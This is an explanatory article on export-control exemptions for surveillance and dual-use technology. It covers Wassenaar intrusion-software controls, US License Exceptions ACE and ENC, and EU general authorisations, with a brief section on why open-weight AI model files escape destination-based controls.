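# Exemptions from export controls on surveillance and dual-use technology, and their use for AI model weights

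## What is an export control, and what counts as an exemption from one?

An export control is a law that requires a company or person to get a government's permission before sending weapons or dual-use items abroad. Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or security uses. Examples include thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can also be used to make mustard gas, and equipment for tapping phones. The permission is called a licence (or an "authorisation" in the EU), and a government grants it for a particular export after the exporter applies.

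Governments do not want to review an application for every controlled export, so they also write exemptions. Here, "exemption" means any rule that allows a controlled export without the usual individual licence. The scope of these exemptions matters a good deal for surveillance equipment, because the customer of concern is often a lawful state agency rather than a smuggler. It has also begun to matter for artificial intelligence, because US export regulations have contained provisions on the files that make up advanced AI models since January 2025.

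### How a control works

Export controls start with a list of items. The EU's list, Annex I of its 2021 dual-use regulation, has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. The entries describe an item's technical features or performance, and mostly not who might want it. Anyone exporting a listed item from the EU needs a licence under the regulation, whose articles appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*.

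An applicant must then tell the national authority where the item is going, who will use it and for what, and must normally supply an end-use statement. Officials weigh treaty commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk of diversion to an unauthorised user or use. They must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical deal. If one has, they must consult it before deciding, but they may still approve the export.

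Control lists lag behind products, so most systems add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when its intended use or user is of concern. The EU has one for weapons of mass destruction and for military use in embargoed countries. It has another for cyber-surveillance items, which are specially designed to monitor people covertly by intercepting, extracting or analysing data from their devices or networks. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item if the authority has told it that the item may be meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns this from its own checks must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The effectiveness of the catch-all therefore depends on what the authority or the exporter knows.

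### Where the lists come from

Much of the EU list, and of most Western lists, comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that agrees on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use technology. The group started work in 1996. According to its *About Us* page, it replaced COCOM, the Cold War export control body, after COCOM's members concluded that an East-West focus no longer made sense. It has a small secretariat in Vienna and makes every decision by consensus.

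Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement enacts the control lists in its own law and decides on each transfer itself, so two members can read the same entry and reach opposite decisions about the same customer. Members report to one another every six months on arms transfers, and on transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items to countries outside the group. Most exemptions are also national, but members sometimes write exclusions into the list entries, as they did in 2017 when they narrowed the controls on hacking tools that they had added in 2013.

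The group needs consensus to change its lists, and Russia is a member. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions and that a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on their own. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU's November 2025 update included items on which the international regimes could not reach unanimity. *Check your material master* (2026), from the trade software firm AEB, reports that another update took effect on 20 November 2026. Individual EU states may also add items, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes the Commission's latest collection of these national lists. Israel is not a member of the group but requires licences for everything on the group's lists,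 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Israel Export Control Information*. It also licenses the marketing of defence products separately from their export.

A product can therefore be on one country's control list but not on its neighbor's, even before any exemptions apply.

### Software, know-how and AI models

A crate passes a customs post and an email does not. Lawmakers have dealt with this by stretching the word "export". In the EU it covers sending software or technology abroad by any electronic means, putting it where people abroad can get at it, and describing controlled technology over the phone. US law is similar. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the opening rules of the US dual-use regulations, a person can release technology by letting a foreigner look at it or by talking about it. (The Bureau is the Commerce Department agency that runs these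 controls.)

Technology can be exported without crossing a border. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the exporting country, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in Texas who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague may need a licence. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

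Export controls on software are harder to enforce than to define, because the seller keeps the original and the buyer can make more copies. If officials change their minds about a shipment of goods, the Bureau may order the cargo returned or unloaded at any port of call under eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. A file sent electronically has no port of call where this could happen. In some cases, US law regulates who can read data rather than where it travels. Sending unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, no third party gets the means of decryption and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

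AI models raise the same difficulty more sharply. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. With hosted access, customers use a model over a network while its weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can watch what they do and close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A company that posts weights this way supplies every country at once, and officials no longer have a destination, an end user or an end use to review.

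### Six kinds of exemption

The broadest exemption is a scope exclusion, a note or definition that takes something out of the control altogether. For instance, US dual-use regulations do not apply to published information and software or to the results of fundamental research. A definition can have the same effect less visibly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.13 Communications intercepting devices; software and technology for communications intercepting devices* covers devices "primarily useful" for secret listening, such as a microphone disguised as a cufflink, but not the parabolic microphones that broadcasters use at sports events.

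A general authorisation leaves the item under control but gives standing permission to any exporter that meets the conditions. The US calls this a License Exception. An EU example, in the annexes to the EU regulation (European Union, 2021), lets exporters send certain telecommunications equipment to countries such as India and South Korea, unless they know it is for abusive monitoring of phones or internet use.

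A government uses a favoured-country list to waive or simplify licensing for destinations it trusts. The EU's main list, as given in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, has ten countries: the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Legally, this is another general authorisation, so the categories overlap. The distinction still matters because trusting a country is a different judgement from considering a product harmless.

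Under a shortened procedure, an exporter still has to apply for a licence, but the authority does less checking. For example, some very sensitive items need a licence even to move between EU countries. If the country they are leaving has already accepted their later export outside the EU, it must issue the transfer licence at once unless circumstances have substantially changed. The extreme case is the automatic licence, which the authority grants more or less as soon as the exporter applies. The application still gives the government a record of who sent what to whom.

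A global licence goes to one exporter and covers a type of item for several customers or countries. A maker of network equipment might get one for all its distributors in South America. In the EU, a global licence normally lasts up to two years. The exporter usually has to run an internal compliance programme, so officials are to some extent vetting the company rather than each sale.

A named-party exemption waives a control for listed companies or institutions, rather than for a country or a type of product. For example, a control on a laboratory instrument might still allow ten named universities to receive it.

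| Kind | Who decides that an export qualifies | Published? | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The exporter, by reading the rules | Yes | Usually nothing |
| General authorisation | The government sets the terms; the exporter judges whether it meets them | Yes | A code on the export filing and the exporter's own records; in the EU also a notice of first use and sometimes a yearly report |
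| Favoured-country list | The government picks the countries; the exporter checks the destination | Usually, though Israel keeps one unpublished | The same as a general authorisation in the EU; elsewhere it varies |
| Shortened procedure | An official, quickly or as a formality | The procedure, yes; single decisions, usually not | An application and a licence |
| Global licence | An official, once for many exports | The rules, yes; the licence itself, usually not | The application, plus whatever reports the national authority asks for |
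| Named-party exemption | The government, name by name | Yes if the names are in a regulation; not necessarily if they are in a letter | Whatever the government makes a condition |

The records in the right-hand column contain less information than they appear to. A US exporter that uses a License Exception thereby certifies that it has met the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* requires the exporter to enter a three-letter symbol in any export filing it has to make and to keep its records. No government official has to review the transaction beforehand. The European Commission reports every year on the number, value and destination of licences and refusals, but an export that never needed an application cannot appear as a refusal.

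### What a government gives up

An exemption saves effort on low-risk exports, and it removes an official's chance to refuse them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created a License Exception for cybersecurity products in *Information Security Controls* (2021), it counted 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing list entries that the rule would affect. Only 120 of them, worth about $1.9 million out of $39 million, had gone to countries where the new exception would be unavailable, so by that count nearly nine shipments in ten could skip the application. The count comes from shipment filings, so it probably misses software sent over a network. The agency estimated that submitting one application takes 29.6 minutes, which doesn't include the wait for an answer.

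Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on how many of the skipped applications officials would have refused, which is hard to find out once nobody files them. A government can limit the damage by keeping the power to withdraw the exemption. The United States may revoke any License Exception without notice, and an EU authority may bar an exporter it has reason to distrust from using the Union's general authorisations. These powers can stop future exports but do little about past ones, particularly if the export was a file.

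Suppose a private firm makes a device that intercepts mobile phone calls, and three customers want it.

One possible buyer is a police force in an allied state. A government willing to rely on the ally's courts could put that state on a favoured-country list and let the device go without an application. A global licence for sales to several allied forces would be more cautious, since an official would have reviewed the firm and its customers at least once. The United States offers neither option through its License Exceptions. It requires a licence to export such devices to any destination, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the only License Exception is for devices going to a US government agency for its official use. The Bureau generally approves licence applications from communications providers, from US federal, state and local government bodies, and from people working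 for either, and it generally denies the rest. An application from a manufacturer selling directly to a Canadian police force therefore seems likely to be denied.

Another customer is a telecoms company in a neutral state, which says it needs the device to test its network. No favoured-country list will help. The EU's general authorisation for civilian telecoms equipment covers only a few types of equipment, and interception gear is not among them. Its authorisation for transfers within a corporate group also excludes interception software and technology, so it would not help even if the telecoms company were the firm's own subsidiary. A named-party exemption could work if the government had vetted the company, and so could a shortened procedure for repeat orders. Under the US policy, this customer may be better placed than the allied police, because a manufacturer under contract with a communications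 provider can expect approval if the work is part of the provider's normal business. The manufacturer would still have to apply, which is useful because a telecoms company can be a front for an interior ministry, and someone should ask who will operate the device.

The last customer is a security service with a record of abuse. Its country should not be on a favoured-country list, nor the service on a named-party list. A general authorisation with a human rights condition is unavailable once the exporter knows what the device is for. The firm would therefore have to apply for an individual licence, which an official could refuse. But a scope exclusion applies regardless of the customer. If the firm put the device's software online for anyone to download, the software would count as published, the US dual-use regulations would not apply to it, and the service could download a copy. If the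 firm offered a newer product that no control list yet described, only a catch-all control could block the sale, and only if the authority or the firm knew enough about the service to invoke it.

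## How do controls on hacking tools spare security research and defence?

Until 2013, no international control list described commercial spyware. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) traces the change to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Privacy International and other campaigners pressed the British government to act, and in 2013 Britain and France negotiated the addition of internet surveillance systems and items related to "intrusion software" to the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list.

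Controls on hacking tools also affect people who defend computer networks, because they use many of the same tools as attackers. Banks hire testers to attack their systems, and researchers who find a flaw in a phone write code that exploits it to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. These people work across borders and often in a hurry, but getting a licence takes time. The Wassenaar members took four years to write exclusions for them, and the United States took more than eight to bring the controls into force.

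### The 2013 entries

The entry on internet surveillance is narrow. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), it targets systems that tap into the backbone of a national or large regional network, extract large amounts of data, search the data for information about particular people and map who is in contact with whom. The entry covers only products that do all of this, so it excludes firewalls and monitoring systems for university campuses. Most states and companies accepted it with little objection.

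The definition of intrusion software caused the argument. It covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract data or alter a program's normal running to make it follow outside instructions. This definition includes both spyware on a dissident's phone and a researcher's demonstration code, known as an exploit.

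Presumably for that reason, the members did not control intrusion software itself. They controlled the equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, such as the toolkit that the Italian firm Hacking Team sold to police and intelligence agencies. But they also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and in export law "technology" includes know-how. An explanation of how an exploit bypasses a phone's defences arguably falls into that category. *Wassenaar public comment*, a submission from security researchers, argued that the definitions covered nearly all the basic building blocks of their work, and that the controls would likely affect publication much as the 1990s controls on strong encryption did.

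The entries affected at least one seller early on. Just Security reported that VUPEN, which sold exploits to the US National Security Agency among others, announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. It did this even though the entries do not cover exploits as such.

### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2015) to put the entries into US law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost the only License Exception would have been for exports to the US government or on its behalf. Companies were already exporting many of the products under License Exception ENC, the general authorisation for encryption products. The proposal would have ended that, although the Bureau expected to compensate by granting broad licences for certain customers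 and destinations. The proposal explicitly covered penetration-testing products, which testers use to attack a network with its owner's permission, and it counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Licence applicants would have had to hand over source code on request.

The Bureau planned to look favourably on exports to some customers, including US companies and subsidiaries outside the riskiest countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it also proposed a presumption of denial for anything with "zero-day" capability, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw the vendor does not yet know about. Much of a security researcher's job is finding such flaws before criminals do.

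The Bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, or expected licensing to burden legitimate business, and many warned that the technology control could cripple research. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) lists defensive products that companies feared would be affected, including penetration-testing tools, forensic toolkits and self-updating antivirus programs. According to Hinck, Symantec, FireEye and other vendors pointed out that legitimate security products also hook into a system and modify its code. Researchers worried that they might need a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

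The Bureau tried to address objections by publishing 32 answers to frequently asked questions, but these drew more objections. In March 2016 Penny Pritzker, then commerce secretary, wrote to companies and associations that the United States had proposed to the other Wassenaar members that they remove the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The law firm Wiggin and Dana noted that all 41 members had to agree, and they did not do so at their meeting that December.

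How far the Wassenaar text was to blame is debatable. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who advised the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already adopted the controls. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, finds that the EU adopted them relatively quickly and argued mostly about human rights and consistent application. The US proposal was also harsher than it had to be, since Wassenaar lets members write their own exceptions. But the vendors objected to the definition as well as to the American version of the rule, and the lack of an outcry in Europe doesn't prove that researchers there found the entries acceptable, since they may not have read them.

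### What the members excluded in 2017

The general notes to the Wassenaar lists already excluded two things before the entries on hacking tools were added. These were basic scientific research and any software or technology in the public domain, which means anything that people may obtain and pass on without restriction. US rules have corresponding exclusions for fundamental research and published material. The exclusion for fundamental research can cover general research whose results the researchers intend to publish.

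These exclusions left a gap for researchers who report flaws privately. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor in private and waits for a fix before publishing anything. Sending the details to a vendor abroad may have required a licence, although posting them online for everybody, including criminals, did not, because they were then public. The Wassenaar Arrangement's briefing *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* gave "bug bounty reports" as an example of something the entries do not control (a bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to outsiders who report flaws). But a researcher facing possible prosecution would want a firmer legal assurance than a briefing slide.

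In December 2017 the members wrote the exclusion into the technology entry. In the US version, which the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in 2021, the controls on technology related to intrusion software "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it, or analysing it with people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", so that they can fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with people responsible for remediation, so that they can deal with the attack.

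The exclusion therefore depends on the recipient's job and the purpose of the exchange, not on how dangerous the information is. A researcher may send a phone's maker a file containing a working method for breaking into the phone, but the exclusion does not apply if she sends the same file to a fellow researcher who is merely curious. A companion note preserves the right of national authorities to check compliance. The Bureau reads this as allowing it to ask for information, and does not expect exporters to do anything extra.

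Another note exempts software from the entry for hacking tools if it is specially designed for, and limited to, providing updates or upgrades and meets two conditions. The update must run only with permission from the owner or administrator of the system receiving it, and the updated software must not be intrusion software or a tool for controlling intrusion software. The exemption therefore covers an antivirus program that updates itself, but not a fake update that installs spyware on a suspect's phone, which meets neither condition.

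The negotiators also narrowed the entries for hardware and software. The 2013 text covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, while the revised text covers tools for its "command and control". A defensive product may have to communicate with malware to study it, but directing malware on someone else's device is closer to what an attacker does. The Bureau and Hinck both attribute this change to the December 2017 meeting. However, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records only the notes and their definitions for these entries, so the rewording probably dates from 2016.

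Security professionals mostly welcomed the clarification. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), Virus Bulletin said the earlier wording could have seriously hindered the disclosure of flaws and the sharing of tools that criminals use to run botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. Hinck was more reserved, because the definition of intrusion software was as broad as before and legitimate tools were still controlled if they were wanted for anything other than disclosure or incident response. For example, the controls still applied to a company selling penetration-testing software to a foreign bank.

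### License Exception ACE

The United States created a general authorisation for such sales, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which took effect with the controls on 7 March 2022. The text in force in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* was current to 6 August 2026, and the Bureau had not amended it since May 2022. An exporter must work through it in roughly the following order.

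An exporter first checks whether ACE covers the item. ACE covers hardware and software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software (entries 4A005 and 4D004 on the US list), technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c), internet surveillance systems (5A001.j), and related software, technology and test equipment. An exporter does not need ACE for a product that is only an exploit, a port scanner, a packet sniffer, or a program that finds vulnerabilities without exploiting them, because this part of the list does not include those products. ACE does not cover a listed item that also falls under the separate US control on covert listening devices.

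Whether ACE applies also depends on the destination. The Bureau sorts countries into lettered groups according to the risks it sees in exporting to them, and a country can be in several groups. ACE is never available for Groups E:1 and E:2, which contain embargoed countries and those that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and Cuba.

Group D covers countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missiles (D:4), and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5). Exporters generally cannot use ACE for a "government end user" of any of these countries. Besides ministries and police forces, the term includes international governmental organisations, state research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. It also includes telephone companies, railways and airports if a government holds a quarter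 of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board.

Group D also includes a few US partners. The Bureau's 2021 rule named Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, which are also in Group A:6, a set of countries that qualify for some other US exceptions. ACE allows the governments of these countries to receive items in two limited cases. Police and courts may receive "digital artifacts", the traces that an attack leaves on a system, for a criminal or civil case. This applies only if the attacked system belonged to a bank or another of the favoured users described below. The national computer emergency team may receive any item that ACE covers, including hacking tools, to respond to an incident, get a flaw fixed or help with a case.

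ACE is less restrictive for private customers, who qualify everywhere except in Groups D:1 (which includes China and Russia), D:5 and E. D:1 and D:5 have exceptions for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and what the regulations call "favorable treatment" users. These are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions, and subsidiaries of US companies. The definition of a government end user excludes them, so a state-owned hospital is not treated as one. In D:1 and D:5, these users can receive hacking tools but not internet surveillance systems, for which a bank would have little legitimate use. ACE also allows deemed exports to private individuals from countries in these two groups. A US company can therefore show controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its California office, even though it could not send the code to most companies in China.

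| Recipient | Country outside Groups D and E | Country in D:2, D:3 or D:4 only | Country in D:1 or D:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government end user | ACE available | Licence needed, apart from the openings for Group A:6 | Licence needed, apart from the openings for Group A:6 |
| Financial firm, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary | ACE available | ACE available | ACE available for hacking tools; licence generally needed for internet surveillance systems |
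| Other private customer | ACE available | ACE available | Licence needed, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |

An exporter that meets the earlier conditions still cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to read, alter or disrupt information or systems without permission from the system's owner or operator. The Bureau applies its usual definition of knowledge, which already covers "reason to know", and refers exporters to its general know-your-customer guidance. Commenters asked for specific guidelines on spotting unauthorised surveillance, but the Bureau declined to write any.

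This condition fits hacking tools better than internet surveillance. A government that monitors a national network with the telephone company's help has the operator's permission, even if the people being watched have not given theirs. On a literal reading, ACE would therefore let a US firm sell a country-wide monitoring system to a government outside Groups D and E, unless the system also counted as a covert listening device. The Bureau believed that making these systems eligible would address concerns from the 2015 comments, but acknowledged that they had attracted far fewer comments than hacking tools had. It is unclear which security researchers, if any, needed this part of the exception.

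### The changes of May 2022 and the encryption exception

The Bureau revised ACE within three months after it took effect. It explained in the Federal Register (2022) that commenters had found the definition of a government end user vague, so it added the list of examples and the 25 per cent threshold. It also simplified the restrictions, whose double negatives had confused several people.

Two of the May rule's changes corrected mistakes in the 2021 rule. The 2021 rule had allowed exporters to send digital artifacts to anyone in a Group D country that was also in A:6, and to send any cybersecurity item to the police and courts there. The Bureau had meant to allow only digital artifacts, and only to the police and courts. The 2021 rule had also accidentally deleted an unrelated entry, 5D001.e, which covers software that police use to search communications data and map a suspect's contacts.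 The deletion took effect in March, so the entry seems to have been missing from the US list for about eleven weeks before the May rule restored it.

The most important change was to License Exception ENC, which covers encryption items. Many hacking tools use encryption, and if those features fall under the US encryption controls, the Bureau classifies the whole working product as an encryption item. Its exporter then has to use ENC rather than ACE. Under ENC, companies can export most encryption products to both government and private users once the company or the Bureau has classified them, but must report certain exports, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions*.

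ENC had no equivalent of ACE's bar on unauthorised use. A company that could not use ACE because it knew its customer planned to break into other people's computers could have added encryption to the tool and exported it under ENC. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) describes the May rule as closing this potential loophole. The same knowledge test now applies to the use of ENC for code-breaking products, network penetration tools and automated tools that analyse vulnerabilities and respond to them.

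The Bureau introduced a new error when it rearranged the restrictions in ACE. It moved the bar on unauthorised use from paragraph (c)(2) to (c)(5), but the new opening paragraph refers readers to (c)(4), which is about private customers in risky countries. The cross-reference that the Bureau added to ENC had the same wrong number.

### Four exports

A researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a router and reports it privately to the manufacturer in Germany. She includes an exploit that demonstrates the flaw and an explanation of how the exploit works. She needs neither a licence nor ACE. The control list doesn't cover the exploit or the report of the flaw. The explanation might count as technology for developing intrusion software, but the 2017 exclusion applies because she is sending it to the people who will fix the flaw.

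The answer would be the same for a private manufacturer in China. According to the Bureau, the exclusion applies regardless of the type of recipient, so it would even cover a report to a state-owned Chinese telephone company. Embargoes and blacklists apply separately, so a report to Iran could still be unlawful. If she wanted to enclose a tool for delivering and commanding exploits, she would have to send it under ACE, because the exclusion covers technology but not software. ACE would cover sending the tool to the private manufacturer, if the manufacturer needed it to fix the flaw, but not to the state-owned telephone company.

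A company that sells a penetration-testing tool to a French bank also has little to do. If the tool can evade detection, launch exploits and extract data, it is on the list, but France is not in Group D or E, and any private customer there qualifies for ACE. It would matter that the customer is a bank only in a D:1 or D:5 country. If the tool uses encryption, as commercial ones typically do, the company would rely on ENC instead and would need the right classification for its product. The company cannot use either exception if it has reason to know that the bank plans to use the tool on a competitor's network.

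The company must apply for a licence to supply the same tool to an Israeli ministry, even for the same purpose. Israel is in Groups D:2, D:3 and D:4, so ACE is not available for its government. Neither of the exceptions for Group A:6 countries applies, because a ministry is not a national emergency team and a penetration-testing tool is not the trace of an attack. Even if the tool uses encryption, the company cannot supply it to the defence ministry under ENC, which according to the Bureau's FAQs does not cover such tools for defence, intelligence and state security customers in Group D.

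A private Israeli security company, by contrast, could receive the tool without a licence if the exporter was satisfied that the company was not acting for the government and did not plan to hack anyone without permission. The exporter would also have to check the Entity List, a trade blacklist to which the Bureau added the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in November 2021. Israel has a large private surveillance industry that sells to states, and the rule leaves the exporter to judge which companies qualify.

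An exporter needs a licence to send the hacking tool to a national or local police force in a Group D state, or to a private consultant working for the police. Police in Cyprus, Israel or Taiwan could receive the traces of a cyberattack on a local hospital without a licence, but the exporter would still need one to send them the tool.

A US firm could also serve foreign clients without relying on ACE. The FAQs explain that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, because the software never leaves the country. The regulations control items, not services, so the firm could use the tool on a foreign client's behalf without needing a licence under this rule. This is convenient for an honest tester. If the client were an abusive police force, other laws, including those against hacking, would have to stop the firm, because ACE's conditions limit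 only what it exports.

### Complaints about complexity

The 2021 rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 proposal. This suggests that the exclusions and ACE had met most of the objections, although some opponents of the first proposal may have moved on by then. Commenters mainly complained that the rule was hard to follow, and lawyers agreed. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Akin Gump, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, attributed the complexity to the rule's attempt to stop malicious uses and certain governments while leaving legitimate security work alone.

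In one of the Bureau's examples, a security professional agrees to train the network defenders of a corporate partner in a D:1 country, and the training involves controlled software. ACE covers the partner's defenders. If local officials also attend, the trainer needs a licence. The trainer would also need one if the only other attendees were technical experts who consult for the government.

One company made a similar point about bug bounties. It would have to find out whether a researcher abroad worked for a government before discussing a flaw with them, and it feared that this would discourage collaboration. The Bureau conceded that exporters would sometimes have to check but refused to change the rule, because a Group D government could otherwise obtain hacking tools through people acting for it. That risk is real, but the Bureau did not explain how a small firm could find out whether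 a researcher known only by an online alias works for an intelligence service.

Other commenters wanted wider definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Researchers often share exploits and techniques with one another to prevent attacks in general, when there is no particular flaw to fix and the recipient is not responsible for fixing one. The Bureau replied that much of what the commenters described was never controlled, such as describing how attackers operate or naming products that contain flaws. That is a fair answer for warnings and general descriptions, but it helps less with detailed instructions for writing an exploit, which remain controlled if a researcher shares them privately with a peer and does not plan to publish them.

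The Bureau responded to the general complaint by postponing the rule by 45 days, promising more outreach, and publishing 18 pages of guidance that answered 34 frequently asked questions. It estimated that the rule would cost exporters $2,520 a year in total, assuming 170 new licence applications a year at about half an hour each and $30 an hour. It estimated 120 of these applications from its shipping records. It had no data on the new entries, so it added another 50 by extrapolating from US exports of telecoms, computer and information services.

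One commenter called the $2,520 estimate a gross underestimation, and the Bureau answered that nobody had provided data or a better figure. Both were right up to a point. The estimate covers filling in forms but omits the time people spend working out that they don't have to file any, which probably makes up most of the burden when most exports qualify for an exception. A large software company can do this work once for each product and spread the expense over many sales, while a researcher working alone has to do it for a single email.

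## How do the EU's general authorisations work, and where do they leave out surveillance tools?

The EU controls hacking tools and internet surveillance systems under the same Wassenaar entries as the United States, but it has no counterpart to License Exception ACE. To avoid applying for a licence, European exporters rely on general authorisations that cover many kinds of dual-use items, from solvents to lasers. A list of exclusions often determines whether an authorisation covers a surveillance tool. The authorisation that companies use most excludes almost none of the surveillance entries, so the tools qualify.

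### Four routes to permission

Article 12 of the 2021 regulation, in the text on EU Monitor, sets out four types of export authorisation. The first, the individual authorisation, lets one exporter supply one customer in one country outside the EU.

The second is the global licence, which can name just the countries it covers and leave the exporter to choose the customers. The authority can ask for the end-use statement that an individual licence normally requires, but doesn't have to.

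Under the EU's 2009 regulation, Italy gave Hacking Team a global licence for its spyware, so the company could sell to agencies in many countries without applying for each one. The government withdrew the licence in 2016, and the company then needed individual licences for customers outside the EU. The 2021 regulation usually requires companies with global licences to run an internal compliance programme, which is a new duty according to the table of corresponding articles in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2016)616* (2021). But Article 12 of the 2021 regulation does not rule out global licences for spyware, and member states still decide how broad to make them.

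A member state can also issue a national general authorisation, which any exporter established there may use. It cannot cover the items in Section I of Annex II, a short list of especially sensitive goods. Exporters may not use it if they know the item is meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in an embargoed country, or as a part for illegally exported arms. The regulation doesn't add a human rights condition, though a member state could.

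The last route is a Union general authorisation, of which there are eight, numbered EU001 to EU008.

### The eight Union authorisations

Five of the eight general authorisations are fairly narrow. EU002 covers certain materials and electronics for Argentina, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. EU003 is for goods returning to their user after repair, EU004 for trade fairs, EU005 for telecoms equipment and EU006 for chemicals.

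The other three have the following terms in the 2021 text of Annex II, as published by the European Union.

| | EU001: close partners | EU007: transfers within a corporate group | EU008: encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Everything on the EU list except Section I | Software and technology only, without Section I and five surveillance entries | Certain encryption products and related software that use published or commercial standards |
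| Destinations | The ten countries on the EU's main favoured-country list | Sixteen countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and Singapore | All countries except the EU001 ten, 41 named others, and any more under an arms embargo or EU dual-use sanctions |
| Before the first export | Registration, if the member state requires it | Registration, a compliance programme and 30 days' notice | Registration and 10 days' notice |
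| Afterwards | Notice of first use within 30 days, unless the member state wants it earlier; other reports if the member state asks | A report at least once a year | Technical data and yearly reports if the authority asks |

Registration is automatic and involves no vetting, and officials must acknowledge it within ten working days. Ireland adds some paperwork by requiring exporters to register for any of the eight authorisations and also write to the minister, according to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Union General Export Authorisation guidance*. The same guidance lists Russia as a destination for three of them, but the Commission removed Russia from the Union authorisations in May 2022, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)19* (2025). An exporter who relied on the Irish guidance could therefore break the law.

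EU007 allows a company to share controlled software and know-how with a wholly owned subsidiary or with a sister company. Under the authorisation's headquarters test, both the exporter's direct parent and whoever ultimately controls it must be in the EU or an EU001 country. A Dutch firm could therefore use EU007 to send source code to its laboratory in India if its owner were Dutch, but not if its owner were Chinese.

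The laboratory may use the code only to develop commercial products and may not share it with anyone outside the group. It must return the code and delete its copies when the work ends or if another company buys the laboratory. The exporter also cannot use EU007 if it knows that the code is for a police, military or intelligence service, or for violating human rights.

EU008 has similar bars to EU007 on security services and human rights abuse, but the buyer can be an unrelated company. That may be why it excludes some countries that qualify for EU007, such as Israel and Malaysia. Products exported under EU008 must use encryption standards that a recognised international body has approved, and the user must not be able to change the encryption easily.

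### Which surveillance tools each one excludes

EU007 excludes five surveillance entries. Four also appear in License Exception ACE: the equipment, software and technology entries for hacking tools (4A005, 4D004 and 4E001.c) and the entry for internet surveillance systems (5A001.j). The fifth, 5A001.f, covers equipment for intercepting or jamming mobile phone communications.

A spyware company therefore can't use EU007 to send its code to a subsidiary in Israel or Singapore. The exclusion doesn't list 5D001.e, the entry for police software that searches communications data. An authority might still treat such software as "related to" interception equipment, which would exclude it.

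EU001 excludes none of the five. It excludes only the items in Section I, mostly nuclear materials, pathogens, toxins and rocket parts. Section I also includes everything in Annex IV, the list of items that need a licence even to move between EU countries, and Annex IV covers code-breaking equipment and its software and technology. The EU therefore requires a licence to send a code-breaking machine to Canada, but not a phone interception system or a spyware toolkit.

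The United States takes nearly the opposite position on interception. An American manufacturer needs a licence to sell a covert phone interception device to the Canadian police, and would probably not get one. A German manufacturer could ship a comparable device under EU001 by citing the authorisation in its customs declaration and notifying the German authority once, within 30 days of first using EU001.

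The case for the European approach is that the ten countries have courts and legislatures to control their own police. But democratic institutions do not always prevent abuse. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into the use of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware and similar products, partly because governments inside the EU had bought them.

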